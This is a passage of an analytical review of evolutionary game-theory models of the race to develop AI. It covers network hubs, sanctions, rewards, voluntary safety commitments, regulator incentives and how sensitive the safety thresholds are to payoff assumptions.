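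On a scale-free network, an Unsafe hub can remain Unsafe. With 40 Unsafe rivals it earns about 36 in total, while a Safe rival with four links earns at most 8.2. The small developer therefore copies the hub, even though Safe pays it more than twice as much per race. Only another well-connected developer can convert the hub, but a Safe hub surrounded by Safe followers earns only 1 per race, so an Unsafe hub with 12% more links earns more in total. In the short race at a disaster risk of 0.5, the Unsafe hub would need a third more links to earn more than the Safe one.

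Cimpeanu and colleagues find that in long races hubs tend to play Unsafe whether or not this benefits developers as a group. The calculation explains how Unsafe play can survive on hubs when it should die out, but not why hubs generally tend towards it.

#### An industry that starts Unsafe

The simulations start with about half the developers Safe, which helps Safe developers a lot in a short race. If everyone else were Unsafe, a Safe hub would earn only 1.8 from each race. At a disaster risk of 0.5, it would need at least 106 links to earn more than an Unsafe rival with four links, and the largest hub usually has fewer than 106.

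In *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, Ichinose and Sayama (2014) tested such a start in the prisoner's dilemma, with all 5,000 players beginning as defectors and occasionally changing strategy at random. In the main version, a cooperator facing a defector earned no less than a defector facing another defector, and cooperation could spread widely when players compared total payoffs. In a harsher version, where the exploited cooperator earned less than two defectors earned from each other, cooperation survived only when the temptation to defect was very small. The short AI race is closer to the harsher version, since a Safe developer earns 1.8 against an Unsafe one, while two Unsafe developers earn 38.3 each.

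### What if a few hubs always play Safe?

A regulator might make a few developers play Safe permanently and hope that others copy them. Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated this by fixing developers to Safe one after another, starting with the best-connected ones.

In a short race at a disaster risk of 0.5, Unsafe play drops sharply as the hubs are fixed as Safe, especially on clustered networks. Fixing the best-connected of the medium-sized developers helps a little more, and then the gains level off. The order matters here too, because the sharp early drop did not appear when Cimpeanu and colleagues fixed the same top 10% of developers but left the largest hubs until last. Fixing only a random tenth of the hubs was not enough to produce it either. On a complete graph, where all developers are equally connected, fixing 10% of them had very little effect on the rest.

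At a disaster risk of 0.1, where developers earn more from Unsafe play, fixing hubs reduces Unsafe play much more gradually. Cimpeanu and colleagues see this as an advantage for a regulator who doesn't know the true risk, because the policy helps a lot if the risk is high and slows development only a little if it is low.

Fixing hubs as Safe has a much larger effect in long races, where fixing only the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, makes the whole population Safe in most runs. The payoffs suggest that, with a detection chance of 0.6, Safe play spreads among small developers without help because it already earns more than Unsafe play between developers with equal numbers of links and the same kinds of rivals. Unsafe hubs are the main obstacle, and a permanently Safe developer that earns more than any of them removes it. In the short race at a disaster risk of 0.5, a small Unsafe developer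 earns more than a small Safe one with the same rivals, so Safe play has to keep spreading from the hubs.

The same hub also makes everyone Safe when the disaster risk is 0.1, even though developers would average 1.15 per round if all were Unsafe and only 1 if all were Safe. Cimpeanu and colleagues regard this as stifling innovation. But a public loss of about 1.5 per round from each disaster would cancel the 0.15 that developers gain when all are Unsafe.

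This influence can also spread unsafe behaviour. In *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci (2006) let a population playing the prisoner's dilemma settle, then made one to five cooperative hubs defect. In about one run in six, cooperation did not recover to its earlier level. A policy that relies on hubs therefore needs to keep them Safe, and the hubs are probably the companies with the most lobbying power.

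Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest easing the race by making the network more unequal. That seems premature, because Pinheiro and Hartmann studied networks between the two extremes and found that intermediate inequality works best for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. More unequal links would also mean more concentrated markets, and the model leaves out the other harms of that concentration.

### Should developers compare totals or averages?

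The hub mechanism works only if small developers compare their total payoffs with a hub's. In the short-race example, a Safe hub with half of its rivals Safe earns 1,056 in total but only 26.4 per race, while its Unsafe rival with four links earns 228 in total and 56.9 per race. The small developer turns Safe if the two compare totals, but the hub turns Unsafe if they compare averages.

Cimpeanu and colleagues repeated their simulations with each developer's payoff divided by its number of links. The scale-free networks then behaved almost like the lattice and the complete graph. A slight improvement remained in the dilemma zone of short races, but in part of the long-race range the scale-free networks produced more Unsafe play than the lattice or the complete graph.

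Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures*, explain why the choice between total and average payoffs matters only when some developers have more rivals than others. If everyone has four rivals, averaging divides every payoff difference by four, which has the same effect as weaker imitation. If some have four and others 40, using totals means that everyone plays the same game, but developers with 40 rivals play it more often. Using averages means that developers are in effect playing different games, because each race's result counts for less to those with more rivals. *Public goods games on any population structure* (2024) reports that totals and averages also agree in group games with weak imitation when all players have the same number of links, and can differ when they don't.

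Tomassini and colleagues divided each player's total payoff by its number of links raised to a power between 0 and 1, so that 0 gives totals and 1 gives averages. Cooperation fell steadily as the power rose, with no clear cutoff for the effect. Ichinose and Sayama found that totals and averages gave increasingly similar results as the average number of links rose from 4 to 16. Cimpeanu and colleagues use an average of four, where the choice between totals and averages matters most.

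#### When each extra race costs something

Total payoffs are a reasonable measure in that a company that sells in 40 markets usually earns more than one that sells in four. But in the simulations, a hub runs 40 races at full speed as easily as a small developer runs four, and each race has its own prize of 10,000. These assumptions may suit a company with many separate products, but they don't suit a single race to general AI, in which a company with 40 rivals can still win only one prize.

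Masuda (2007), in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, kept totals but charged players for every game they played. In this prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earned 1 each before the charge, and the networks had 5,000 players with eight links on average. The results fell into three ranges:

- With a charge below 0.24, hubs earned the most and spread cooperation.
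- Between 0.24 and about 2, the advantage of scale-free networks shrank and then vanished. At a charge of 0.3 they still helped if the temptation to defect was moderate, and at 1 they no longer helped at all.
- Above about 2, hubs lost so much by playing often that they copied their less connected neighbours. Those neighbours kept their original strategies for a very long time.

The charge made no difference on networks where everyone had the same number of links, because everyone paid the same amount.

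A new calculation applies the same test to the AI race. In the short race at a disaster risk of 0.5, a charge of 23 per round for each race would erase the Safe hub's initial lead over an Unsafe rival with four links. That is less than half of the 51 that a Safe developer earns against a Safe rival, but 23 times the cost of safety. The hub mechanism could therefore still work under fairly high charges in a short race with a very large prize. In the long race at a disaster risk of 0.3, a charge of only about 0.8 would help safety by stopping an Unsafe hub from out-earning a Safe rival with four links.

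### Copying developers you don't race

Cimpeanu and colleagues use the same network for racing and copying. In practice, a company might copy the safety practices of a firm it never competes with, or compete with a firm whose practices it can't see. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) extends the theory to separate networks for interaction and copying, in a game where cooperators give up some of their own payoff to benefit their partners. Its condition for cooperation to be favored compares a player with others two copying steps away. Cooperation gains an advantage only to the extent that a cooperator's partners are more likely to cooperate than those other players' partners.

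In the AI race, therefore, a Safe hub benefits from its followers only if it also races them. Suppose the developers that copy the hub all compete elsewhere, and half of its own rivals remain Safe. Its total in the short-race example then stays at 1,056 instead of rising to 2,040. An Unsafe hub in the same position still earns 2,277, so a Safe hub that compares itself with the Unsafe one will switch. Even influential companies would therefore not set off the process in the simulations by sharing safety practices across separate markets.

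### Do people follow well-connected players?

All of this assumes that developers copy whoever earns more. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested whether networks matter when people make the choices. They recruited 1,229 final-year school students in Spain and placed 625 on a square lattice with four neighbours each and 604 on an unequal network with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. In each of 51 rounds, a student chose either to cooperate with all neighbours or to defect against all of them. Two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector got nothing.

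Cooperation fell from around 60% to about 30% on both networks, with almost identical curves. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if their neighbours had also cooperated. Differences in earnings did not help predict what students did next. Gracia-Lázaro (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, had predicted that there would be no network effect, using a model based on how people behaved in an earlier experiment.

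This is evidence against the copying rule, but weaker evidence against the hub mechanism. The students saw their neighbours' earnings averaged per link, so they could not see that a hub was earning far more in total. The simulations also predict little benefit from unequal links when earnings are averaged this way. The largest hub had only 16 neighbours, and the game was a prisoner's dilemma without disasters or a prize.

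Other experiments show that a fixed network can affect whether people cooperate. *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation* reports that cooperation stayed high and stable as long as the benefits it created exceeded the number of neighbours. That condition becomes harder to meet as people gain neighbours, so the result offers little support for a mechanism that relies on the best-connected people.

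In the AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, people's choices also followed their opponent's last action. Companies may behave differently from students, partly because they can often see a rival's revenue but may not learn for years which precautions it skipped.

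## What happens when safe developers are sped up or unsafe ones slowed down?

Slowing an Unsafe developer or speeding up a Safe one has a modest effect in a short race unless it changes who wins. Han and colleagues studied incentives that act on speed because the prize is so large that neither subsidies for safety nor lost market income matters much. To Always Safe and Always Unsafe, their model adds two kinds of developer that play Safe in every round, one that sanctions Unsafe rivals and one that rewards Safe rivals.

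### Sanctions that slow both sides equally

When a rival plays Unsafe, a sanctioning developer cuts the rival's speed in the next round and loses some speed itself. The cut stays the same size however often the rival plays Unsafe. If each side loses half a step per round in the usual 100-round race with a speed gain of 1.5, the Unsafe developer slows from 1.5 to 1 and the sanctioning one from 1 to 0.5.

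The Unsafe developer still wins, but it needs about 100 rounds instead of 67, so the prize averages about 100 per round instead of 150.

| Payoff to | against a sanctioning developer | against Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctioning developer | 51 | 0.3 |
| Always Unsafe | 103.2 × (1 − p) | 77 × (1 − p) |

Sanctioning is risk-dominant if 51.3 exceeds 180.2 × (1 − p), which means a disaster risk (p) above 0.72. Without sanctions the threshold is 0.78. Counting only the prize, Han and colleagues give the general condition as

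p > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r)

where r is the number of rounds until the Unsafe developer finishes. A stronger sanction makes the race longer and lowers the threshold. (Han and colleagues write that a smaller r makes the condition easier to meet, but their formula implies the opposite.)

| Speed each side loses | Unsafe developer's speed | Sanctioning developer's speed | Sanctioning is risk-dominant if p is above |
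|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.33 |

In the last row, neither developer ever finishes, and the negative speed means the sanctioning developer destroys its own earlier progress. This removes the dilemma zone, and Han and colleagues recommend the strongest possible sanction. I doubt many companies would wreck their own project to stop a rival.

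The milder sanctions in the table help only because the model counts payoffs per round. The Unsafe developer still collects the same prize of 10,000 but waits longer for it. If developers compared their winnings per race, the threshold would be 0.67 in each of the first three rows, according to a new calculation that counts only the prize.

### Sanctions that change the winner

A sanction is much more powerful if it slows its target more than its user. An Unsafe developer starts out half a step per round faster, so the sanctioning developer can pull ahead only if the sanction slows the target by over half a step more than it slows the sanctioning developer. Suppose the target slows by 1 step per round and the sanctioning developer by 0.3. Their speeds are then 0.5 and 0.7, and the sanctioning developer wins after about 142 rounds. It earns 71.5 per round and its Unsafe rival earns 1.7, according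 to the published formulas.

Sanctions of this kind also help when every developer starts Unsafe. In an all-Unsafe population, a lone Always Safe developer earns more than its rivals only if the disaster risk is above 0.99, while a lone sanctioning developer does so at any risk above 0.07. In a new calculation with 100 developers, an imitation strength of 0.1 and a disaster risk of 0.6, the population is all Unsafe about 1% of the time with these sanctions and practically always without them.

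The remaining 1% comes from a cycle that Han and colleagues describe. When everyone plays Safe, nobody has to sanction, so Always Safe developers earn the same as sanctioning ones and can replace them by chance. Unsafe developers then spread among the Always Safe ones until sanctioning developers displace the unsafe ones.

At a disaster risk of 0.2, developers would earn more if all were Unsafe, but the same kind of calculation shows that the same sanction keeps the population Safe over 98% of the time. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, and they find it whenever sanctions burden the user little and the target heavily. As before, their measure leaves out effects on the public.

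In the model, only Safe developers can slow their rivals. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a company might also do this for selfish reasons, for example with a cyberattack. If Unsafe developers could slow Safe ones, Safe developers might lose their advantage.

### Rewards that speed up a Safe rival

A rewarding developer gives up some of its own speed to speed up any rival that plays Safe, perhaps by sharing staff or knowledge. Suppose the reward adds 1 to the rival's speed and takes 0.5 from the giver's. Two rewarding developers then each move at 1.5, as fast as Unsafe ones but without the risk. These are the payoffs per round from Han and colleagues' matrix.

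| Payoff to | against Always Safe | against Always Unsafe | against a rewarding developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 51 | 0.6 | 201 |
| Always Unsafe | 152.4 × (1 − p) | 77 × (1 − p) | 152.4 × (1 − p) |
| Rewarding developer | 1 | 0.6 | 76 |

Rewarding is risk-dominant against Always Unsafe if 76.6 exceeds 229.4 × (1 − p), which requires a disaster risk above 0.67. The general condition, again counting only the prize, is

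p > 1 − (1 + speed given − speed lost)/(3s)

A reward therefore lowers the threshold only if it adds more speed than it takes away, whereas a sanction lowers it even when both sides lose the same amount of speed.

When all developers reward one another, each earns 76, compared with 51 when all are Always Safe. But an Always Safe developer that accepts help and gives none earns 201, so Always Safe developers displace the rewarding ones. Unsafe developers can then displace the Always Safe ones. Han and colleagues find that rewarding developers are always rare, though they can be an intermediate step from Unsafe to Safe play.

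In the model, sanctions usually reduce Unsafe play in the dilemma zone at least as well as rewards do. The exception is a reward where the giver loses a lot and the receiver gains much more. For example, when the giver loses 1.5 and the receiver gains 3, the threshold falls to 0.44. At a disaster risk of 0.75, this reward leaves less Unsafe play than a sanction of the same size.

Even such a generous reward is unlikely to change an all-Unsafe population, because a lone rewarding developer has nobody to exchange help with and loses every race. Its chance of taking over is about 1 in 300 million in a new calculation with an imitation strength of 0.1 and a disaster risk of 0.75.

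Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the disaster risk is unknown, because rewards don't suppress Unsafe play when the risk is low. They recommend sanctions when the risk is clearly high. This advice makes sense if the worst mistake is to slow down useful innovation. If a disaster would also hurt the public, uncertainty about the risk is a reason to prefer sanctions.

When some developers sanction and others reward, the sanctioning developers displace the rewarding ones because they accept the rewarders' help without helping in return. The result is then much the same as with sanctions alone.

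### Sanctions only for those who promise to be safe

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which two developers decide whether to expose themselves to sanctions. Before the race, each can offer to commit to Safe play, and the agreement holds only if both accept. A developer that signs and then plays Unsafe can be sanctioned, but one that refuses to sign can play Unsafe without being sanctioned.

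The model has five strategies:

- *Sanctioning signatories* play Safe under an agreement and slow a partner that breaks it.
- *Non-sanctioning signatories* also keep the agreement but leave punishment to others.
- *Cheats* sign and then play Unsafe.
- *Unsafe outsiders* never sign and always play Unsafe.
- *Safe outsiders* never sign but always play Safe.

The agreement works because both kinds of honest signatory play Unsafe when a rival refuses to sign. They then move as fast as an Unsafe outsider and no longer lose the prize to it. Ignoring any cost of signing, signatories earn 77 × (1 − p) against an outsider and 51 against each other, where p is the risk of disaster. An outsider earns 77 × (1 − p) whether or not its rival has signed. Signing therefore gives a higher payoff when 51 exceeds 77 × (1 − p), which happens when p is above 0.34. Above that same risk, developers as a group earn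 more if all are Safe, so individual and group interests no longer conflict.

The simulations show the same pattern. Unsafe outsiders dominate at low disaster risks, and sanctioning signatories dominate in the lower part of the dilemma zone. At higher risks, Safe outsiders are the most common. When developers cannot refuse the agreement, sanctions that put little burden on those who impose them suppress Unsafe play in much of the innovation zone, while more burdensome sanctions leave a lot of it in the dilemma zone.

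Sanctions are still necessary to deter cheats. If a sanction slows each side by a full step per round, a cheat earns 54.5 × (1 − p) against a sanctioning signatory, where p is the disaster risk. This is less than the 51 it could earn honestly unless p is below about 0.06. But signatories that don't sanction can spread by chance while nobody cheats, and cheats can then exploit them. Han and colleagues find that some cheats survive when sanctions greatly slow the developers imposing them, and they suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation as another deterrent.

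They also tested sanctions from an outside institution, which slowed cheats by half a step or a full step without slowing anyone else, and found similar results. When the institution instead sanctioned every Unsafe developer, it again suppressed risk-taking at low disaster risks. The smaller penalty suppressed it less but also left more Unsafe play in the dilemma zone.

An agreement that relies on its members being reckless towards outsiders seems fragile. Han and colleagues write that safety outcomes are similar if signatories play Safe regardless, but this seems inconsistent with the payoffs. A signatory that stayed Safe against an Unsafe outsider would earn only 0.6 and could not sanction it, so the threshold between the two would return to 0.78. Larger races could also be a problem, because if an agreement needed everyone's consent, a single refusal among five developers would release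 the other four from their promises. Han and colleagues leave agreements among more than two developers to future work.

### Why would a regulator do its job?

An institution that slows Unsafe developers has to find them first. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) study this problem in a model with 50 AI companies and 50 private regulators paid by a government. A regulator can spend money on good detection tools or save it and detect nothing. Companies see which kind of regulator they have before they choose how to behave. A regulator that catches an Unsafe company slows it to a fraction of the Safe speed.

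Detection hardly matters in the base model's short races, but it matters much more if being caught slows a company down. Suppose a caught company has to stop completely, so that a Safe rival gets the prize. At a speed gain of 1.5 and a disaster risk of 0.6, Safe becomes risk-dominant once the regulator catches about 24% of Unsafe companies. This threshold is a new calculation from the model's payoffs and counts only the prize.

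Bova and colleagues find that paying regulators a bounty for each Unsafe company they catch is self-defeating. Once good regulators have deterred unsafe development, they have nobody to catch and earn no bounties, so they stop paying for good detection. Companies then return to unsafe development. Bova and colleagues instead recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. This requires the government to have some ability to detect unsafe behaviour itself.

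These payments can still lead to over-regulation when the disaster risk is low and the speed gain is high. Bova and colleagues therefore advise against very generous payments unless AI systems could greatly harm people outside the industry.

### Helping a few well-connected Safe developers

Sanctions and rewards between rivals require many developers to take part. In their supplement, Cimpeanu and colleagues tested whether an outside investor could achieve something similar by helping a small number of influential developers. They used the clustered networks in which developers readily copy hubs because hubs earn more in total. They fixed a random tenth of the hubs to Safe and gave them one of two kinds of help in a short race:

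- *Acceleration* added 200 per round to the hub's payoff, which is what the prize is worth to a developer that wins at twice the Safe speed.
- *Funding* added 10 million, enough that any developer comparing itself with the hub would copy it.

Both produced only a very slight improvement. Funding was more useful when the disaster risk was low, and acceleration when it was high.

The small number of hubs probably explains most of the disappointing result. By the standard formula for such networks, only about ten of the 1,000 developers have enough links to count as hubs, so a tenth of the hubs is roughly one developer. Small rivals also tend to copy a Safe hub without help if enough of the hub's rivals are Safe.

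The bonus matters more when the hub has only Unsafe rivals. At a disaster risk of 0.5, a Safe hub with 40 links to Unsafe rivals earns a total of 72 per round without help, while an Unsafe developer with four links, also all to Unsafe rivals, earns 153. Acceleration raises the hub's total to 272. But at a disaster risk of 0.1, the small Unsafe developer earns about 275, so the hub needs the larger bonus to attract imitators. This may be why funding helped more at low risk. There is no reason in the payoffs for a smaller bonus to ever work better than a larger one. The supplement shows typical runs of this test rather than averages, so any advantage of acceleration at high risk could be chance.

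#### The accelerated hubs don't win any races

The bonus doesn't move the hub closer to the goal, so an Unsafe rival still beats it and takes the prize. The test therefore can't show what would happen if a Safe developer became fast enough to win.

A Safe developer that actually moved at twice the normal speed would finish in 50 rounds, ahead of an Unsafe rival that needs 67. If it were a hub with 40 Unsafe rivals, it would win about 8,000 per round across all its races, instead of receiving a bonus of 200. At a disaster risk of 0.5, each rival's earnings from its race with the hub would fall from 75.6 to less than 1. Rivals would then have more reason to copy the hub and less to gain from staying Unsafe. But a developer that copied the hub's safety policy without the same acceleration would still lose to developers that stayed Unsafe.

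Accelerating every Safe developer would avoid that problem. A government could do this by offering extra computing power to any developer that followed safety precautions. A new calculation gives these thresholds for a speed gain of 1.5 in the base model without a network, counting only the prize.

| Safe developers' speed | Safe is risk-dominant if p is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 |
| 1.4 | 0.69 |
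| 1.6 | 0 (any risk) |

The threshold drops to zero once Safe developers are faster than Unsafe ones. Developers as a group would then also earn more by being Safe at every level of disaster risk, so this policy would not cause over-regulation in Han and colleagues' sense. But it would require a government to speed up Safe developers by more than 50% and to withhold that help from Unsafe ones.

The sudden drop again occurs because the fastest developer wins the whole prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, points out that most existing models assume such winner-takes-all races, although several advanced AI systems might coexist. If the market had room for several winners, smaller amounts of help could make more difference, and overtaking the Unsafe developers would matter less.

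## How far do the results depend on payoff and update assumptions?

In the base model's short race, developers earn more when all are Safe if the disaster risk is above 0.33, and Safe is risk-dominant above 0.78. Both figures depend on how the model counts payoffs or on how developers copy each other. The calculations below change one assumption at a time. Those without a named source are new and use the 100-round race with a speed gain of 1.5. The thresholds are based only on the prize, while the other figures include market income and the cost of safety.

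### Payoff per round or per race

Han and colleagues count payoffs per round, which makes an all-Unsafe population look 50% more productive than an all-Safe one, before accounting for disasters, even though each race still has only one prize.

If developers instead count their winnings per race, two Safe developers get 5,000 each and two Unsafe ones get 5,000 × (1 − p), where p is the disaster risk. All-Safe therefore earns more whenever p is above zero, and the innovation zone disappears. Safe is risk-dominant if 5,000 exceeds 15,000 × (1 − p), which requires p to be above two-thirds.

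| | Payoff per round | Payoff per race |
|---|---|---|
| All-Safe pays developers more if p is above | 0.33 | 0 |
| Unsafe takes over from any mixed start if p is below | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Safe is risk-dominant if p is above | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The per-race thresholds do not depend on the speed gain, because a developer that is 1% faster wins the same prize as one that is three times as fast. The finding that a larger speed gain makes Unsafe play spread under a wider range of risks in a short race therefore depends entirely on counting payoffs per round.

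Counting payoffs per round makes sense for a company that starts its next race as soon as it finishes the last one, because faster races let it compete for more prizes. In a race that happens once, finishing early is worth more only to an impatient developer. An Unsafe developer finishes 33 rounds early, which makes the prize worth 1.5 times as much only if the developer discounts future income by about 1.2% per round. If a round is a month, the Safe race takes just over eight years and the discount rate is about 16% a year, which a risky business might well use. If a round is a week, the rate is 88% a year, which is hard to believe. At a more ordinary 10% a year with weekly rounds, the two thresholds would be 0.06 and 0.69, close to the per-race values.

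(Totals per race would be misleading in a long race, where a developer that finished early would seem to give up market income that it could probably go on earning.)

### Who suffers the disaster?

In a variant by Han and colleagues, a Safe rival shares the loss from a disaster. This barely changes the results for a short race, where the threshold for Always Safe rises by only 0.002 even if the rival loses everything it has earned.

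A disaster could do much more damage than wiping out this year's earnings. Suppose it also costs both developers 100 per round, as much as the prize is worth to a Safe winner, and that two Unsafe developers share a single chance p of causing it. These are the payoffs at a disaster risk of 0.6, counting only the prize and the loss.

| Payoff to | against Always Safe | against Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
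| Always Safe | 50 | −60 |
| Always Unsafe | 0 | −30 |

Safe is now risk-dominant and stays so as long as the disaster risk is above 0.54. If two Unsafe developers can each cause the disaster independently, the threshold is 0.46. A developer still has a reason to play Unsafe against an Unsafe rival, because the danger already exists and playing Unsafe at least lets it compete for the prize. But against a Safe rival, playing Unsafe creates a danger that did not exist before, and the developer bears part of it.

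This effect depends on only the two developers in the race bearing the loss. If each disaster instead hurts all 100 developers equally, the difference in payoff between any two developers they compare is unchanged, and the threshold for Safe returns to 0.78 however large the loss is. If the expected loss to each developer is the same as in the previous example, all-Safe gives a higher payoff above a risk of 0.14, so the dilemma zone runs from 0.14 to 0.78.

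Imitation is therefore a poor model of how developers would respond to the risk of a global catastrophe. A developer that copies higher earners has no reason to hold back, although one that thinks ahead might do so because it would be among the victims.

Thinking ahead does not remove the problem, however. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs anticipate the consequences of their choices, and a catastrophe at one lab destroys every lab's stake. Each lab still bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the paper's main example, three labs race, the most dangerous period of development lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A shared limit on research would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%.

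The paper then splits this gap between two causes, the contest for the prize and labs ignoring the danger to others. Removing the contest first closes over 90% of the gap, and averaging over both orders of removal attributes 65% of it to the contest. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, these figures are 69% and 44%. The percentages are not measurements, because the example takes the racing speed as given and sets the strength of the contest to match it, but they suggest that shared danger alone would not stop a race for a large prize.

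### Whose welfare counts?

The lower threshold, which separates the innovation zone from the dilemma zone, depends directly on measuring welfare by the developers' average payoff. If each disaster also costs the public h times the prize per round, all-Safe is better for developers and public together when

p > (s − 1)/(s + 2h)

At a speed gain of 1.5, the lower threshold falls from 0.33 when there is no public harm to 0.20 when the harm is half the prize, 0.14 when it equals the prize and 0.02 when it is ten times the prize. The upper threshold stays at 0.78 because harm to the public doesn't affect what developers earn or whom they copy. Counting public harm enlarges the dilemma zone and leaves very little of the innovation zone if the harm from AI disasters could be much larger than the profits from AI.

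The public can also gain from speed. If customers benefit as much from a successful product as its developer does, and lose that benefit in a disaster, the threshold for a public harm equal to the prize rises from 0.14 to 0.20. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* leaves out both losses outside the labs and customers' gains, so it distinguishes its common rule from a social optimum.

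Average payoffs also don't show who gains and who loses. Even in the innovation zone, a risk-averse developer might prefer the lower but certain payoff of an all-Safe population to a higher average payoff with a 30% chance of ruin.

### What if the loser gets part of the prize?

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* describes one alternative to winner-takes-all races, in which open and commercial AI models coexist by specialising in different tasks, prices and kinds of use. Developers can also share safety tests, or agree in advance to share extraordinary profits, as in the proposed Windfall Clause.

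A simple way to relax the assumption is to divide the prize in proportion to speed, as the base model already divides market income. At a speed gain of 1.5, an Unsafe developer then gets 60% of the prize and its Safe rival gets 40%, which the rival keeps whether or not the Unsafe developer has a disaster. Each collects its share when it finishes. Safe is risk-dominant if

p > 1 − (s + 3)/(s(3s + 1))

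| Speed gain (s) | Safe is risk-dominant above, winner takes all | Safe is risk-dominant above, prize divided by speed | All-Safe pays developers more above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

This payoff change affects the role of speed more than any other. A developer that gains 1% in speed by skipping safety now has almost no reason to do so, but one that triples its speed has nearly as much reason as before. The dilemma zone also shrinks (to between 0.33 and 0.45 at a speed gain of 1.5) because developers who cut corners take less from those who don't.

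The review also objects that existing models leave out users, whose trust may affect how fast AI develops. The base model fixes the market income at 4 per round, regardless of how many disasters have occurred. If a scandal made customers avoid the whole industry, Safe and Unsafe developers would both lose income, and the loss would again cancel out when their payoffs are compared. Customers' distrust would favour safety only if they could tell Safe developers from Unsafe ones.

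### How strongly do developers respond to payoffs?

At a disaster risk of 0.6, with half the population playing each strategy, Safe developers earn 25.8 per round and Unsafe ones earn 45.9. This difference of about 20 affects copying.

| Imitation strength | Chance that a Safe developer copies an Unsafe one | Share of time that 100 developers are all Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | practically 100% |
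| 0.01 | 0.55 | practically 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.505 | 88% |
| 0.0001 | 0.5005 | 55% |

The last column assumes that developers rarely try a strategy at random. At an imitation strength of 0.001, the outcome of a single comparison is almost random, but a takeover requires many comparisons, so the small bias accumulates. Han and colleagues tried strengths from 0.001 to 0.1 in short races and found the same three zones. They add that encouragement might help even outside the dilemma zone if developers imitate too weakly to settle on the action with the higher payoff.

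Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008) prove in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* that, with two strategies, the strength of imitation never changes which one is more common in the long run. This explains why the upper threshold is so stable. The proof covers any copying rule that depends only on payoff differences, provided that each developer's payoff is a sum or average over its races with individual rivals.

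With fewer developers, the disaster risk must be higher for Safe to be more common than Unsafe. Under Antal and colleagues' condition, the threshold is 0.78 with 100 developers, 0.81 with ten and 0.85 with five. This is because a developer can't race itself, so an Unsafe developer has one more Safe rival to beat than a Safe developer has to share with. The difference hardly matters among 100 developers, but only a few companies compete to build the most advanced AI.

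The effect of a given imitation strength also depends on the size of the payoffs. In a million-round race at the same disaster risk of 0.6, Unsafe developers earn only 0.08 more per round than Safe ones in an evenly split population. At a strength of 0.1, a Safe developer then copies an Unsafe one with probability 0.502, compared with 0.88 in the short race. With only Always Safe and Always Unsafe available, the population is all Unsafe about 69% of the time in the long race, compared with practically always in the short one. Unsafe is still risk-dominant in the long race, and its share is lower only because developers respond less to a smaller payoff difference. Comparing short and long races at one imitation strength therefore mixes changes in which strategy the payoffs favor with changes in how strongly developers respond to them.

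### What if developers often experiment?

The base model assumes that developers very rarely try a strategy at random. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen's result holds for any rate of such experimentation, so with two strategies the rate does not change the threshold. Experimentation can still move a population out of a state in which it would otherwise be stuck.

Inside the compliance zone, Unsafe play is nearly permanent only if developers experiment fairly rarely. The exploration rate is the chance that a developer due to reconsider picks a strategy at random instead of comparing payoffs. In a very large population that starts all Unsafe, with a disaster risk of 0.8 and an imitation strength of 0.1, Safe spreads by imitation only once about 42% of developers play it. At an exploration rate of 10%, the population remains about 90% Unsafe. Above a rate of about 18%, random choices alone raise the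 share of Safe developers past 42%, and at 20% the population settles at about 84% Safe.

With three or more strategies, exploration can also change which one is favoured. *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* (Antal, Traulsen and colleagues, 2008) derives two conditions for a strategy to be favoured under weak imitation. When exploration is rare, the strategy must do well in takeovers against each of the others. When exploration is frequent, all strategies remain roughly equally common, and the strategy must earn more than the average in that mixture.

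Adding Conditionally Safe to the short race leaves the threshold at 0.78 when experiments are rare but lowers it to 0.73 when they are frequent. Two of the three strategies then start by playing Safe, so a Safe developer meets more Safe rivals and shares the prize more often. The result therefore depends on which strategies the modeller includes. If the modeller kept adding strategies that always play Safe against each other but lose to Unsafe, the threshold would approach two-thirds.

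Games with punishment can show larger reversals. Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues (2009), in *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games*, simulated 100 players who could contribute to a common fund, contribute and punish those who didn't, or contribute nothing. When exploration was rare, players who contributed nothing took over. When it was frequent, contributors became the most common because a few punishers were always present. The calculations for sanctioning developers in the AI race also assume rare exploration, so frequent exploration might change their results more than those for the basic race.

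People often experiment with their strategy in laboratory games. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010), 400 biology students played a prisoner's dilemma for small sums of money. They played 25 rounds in groups of 16, each with four neighbours. When all four neighbours had made the same choice as the student, there was nobody different to imitate, yet students still switched about a quarter of the time (28% after cooperating and 25% after defecting). A random choice between two strategies produces a switch only half the time, so this corresponds to an exploration rate of around 50%.

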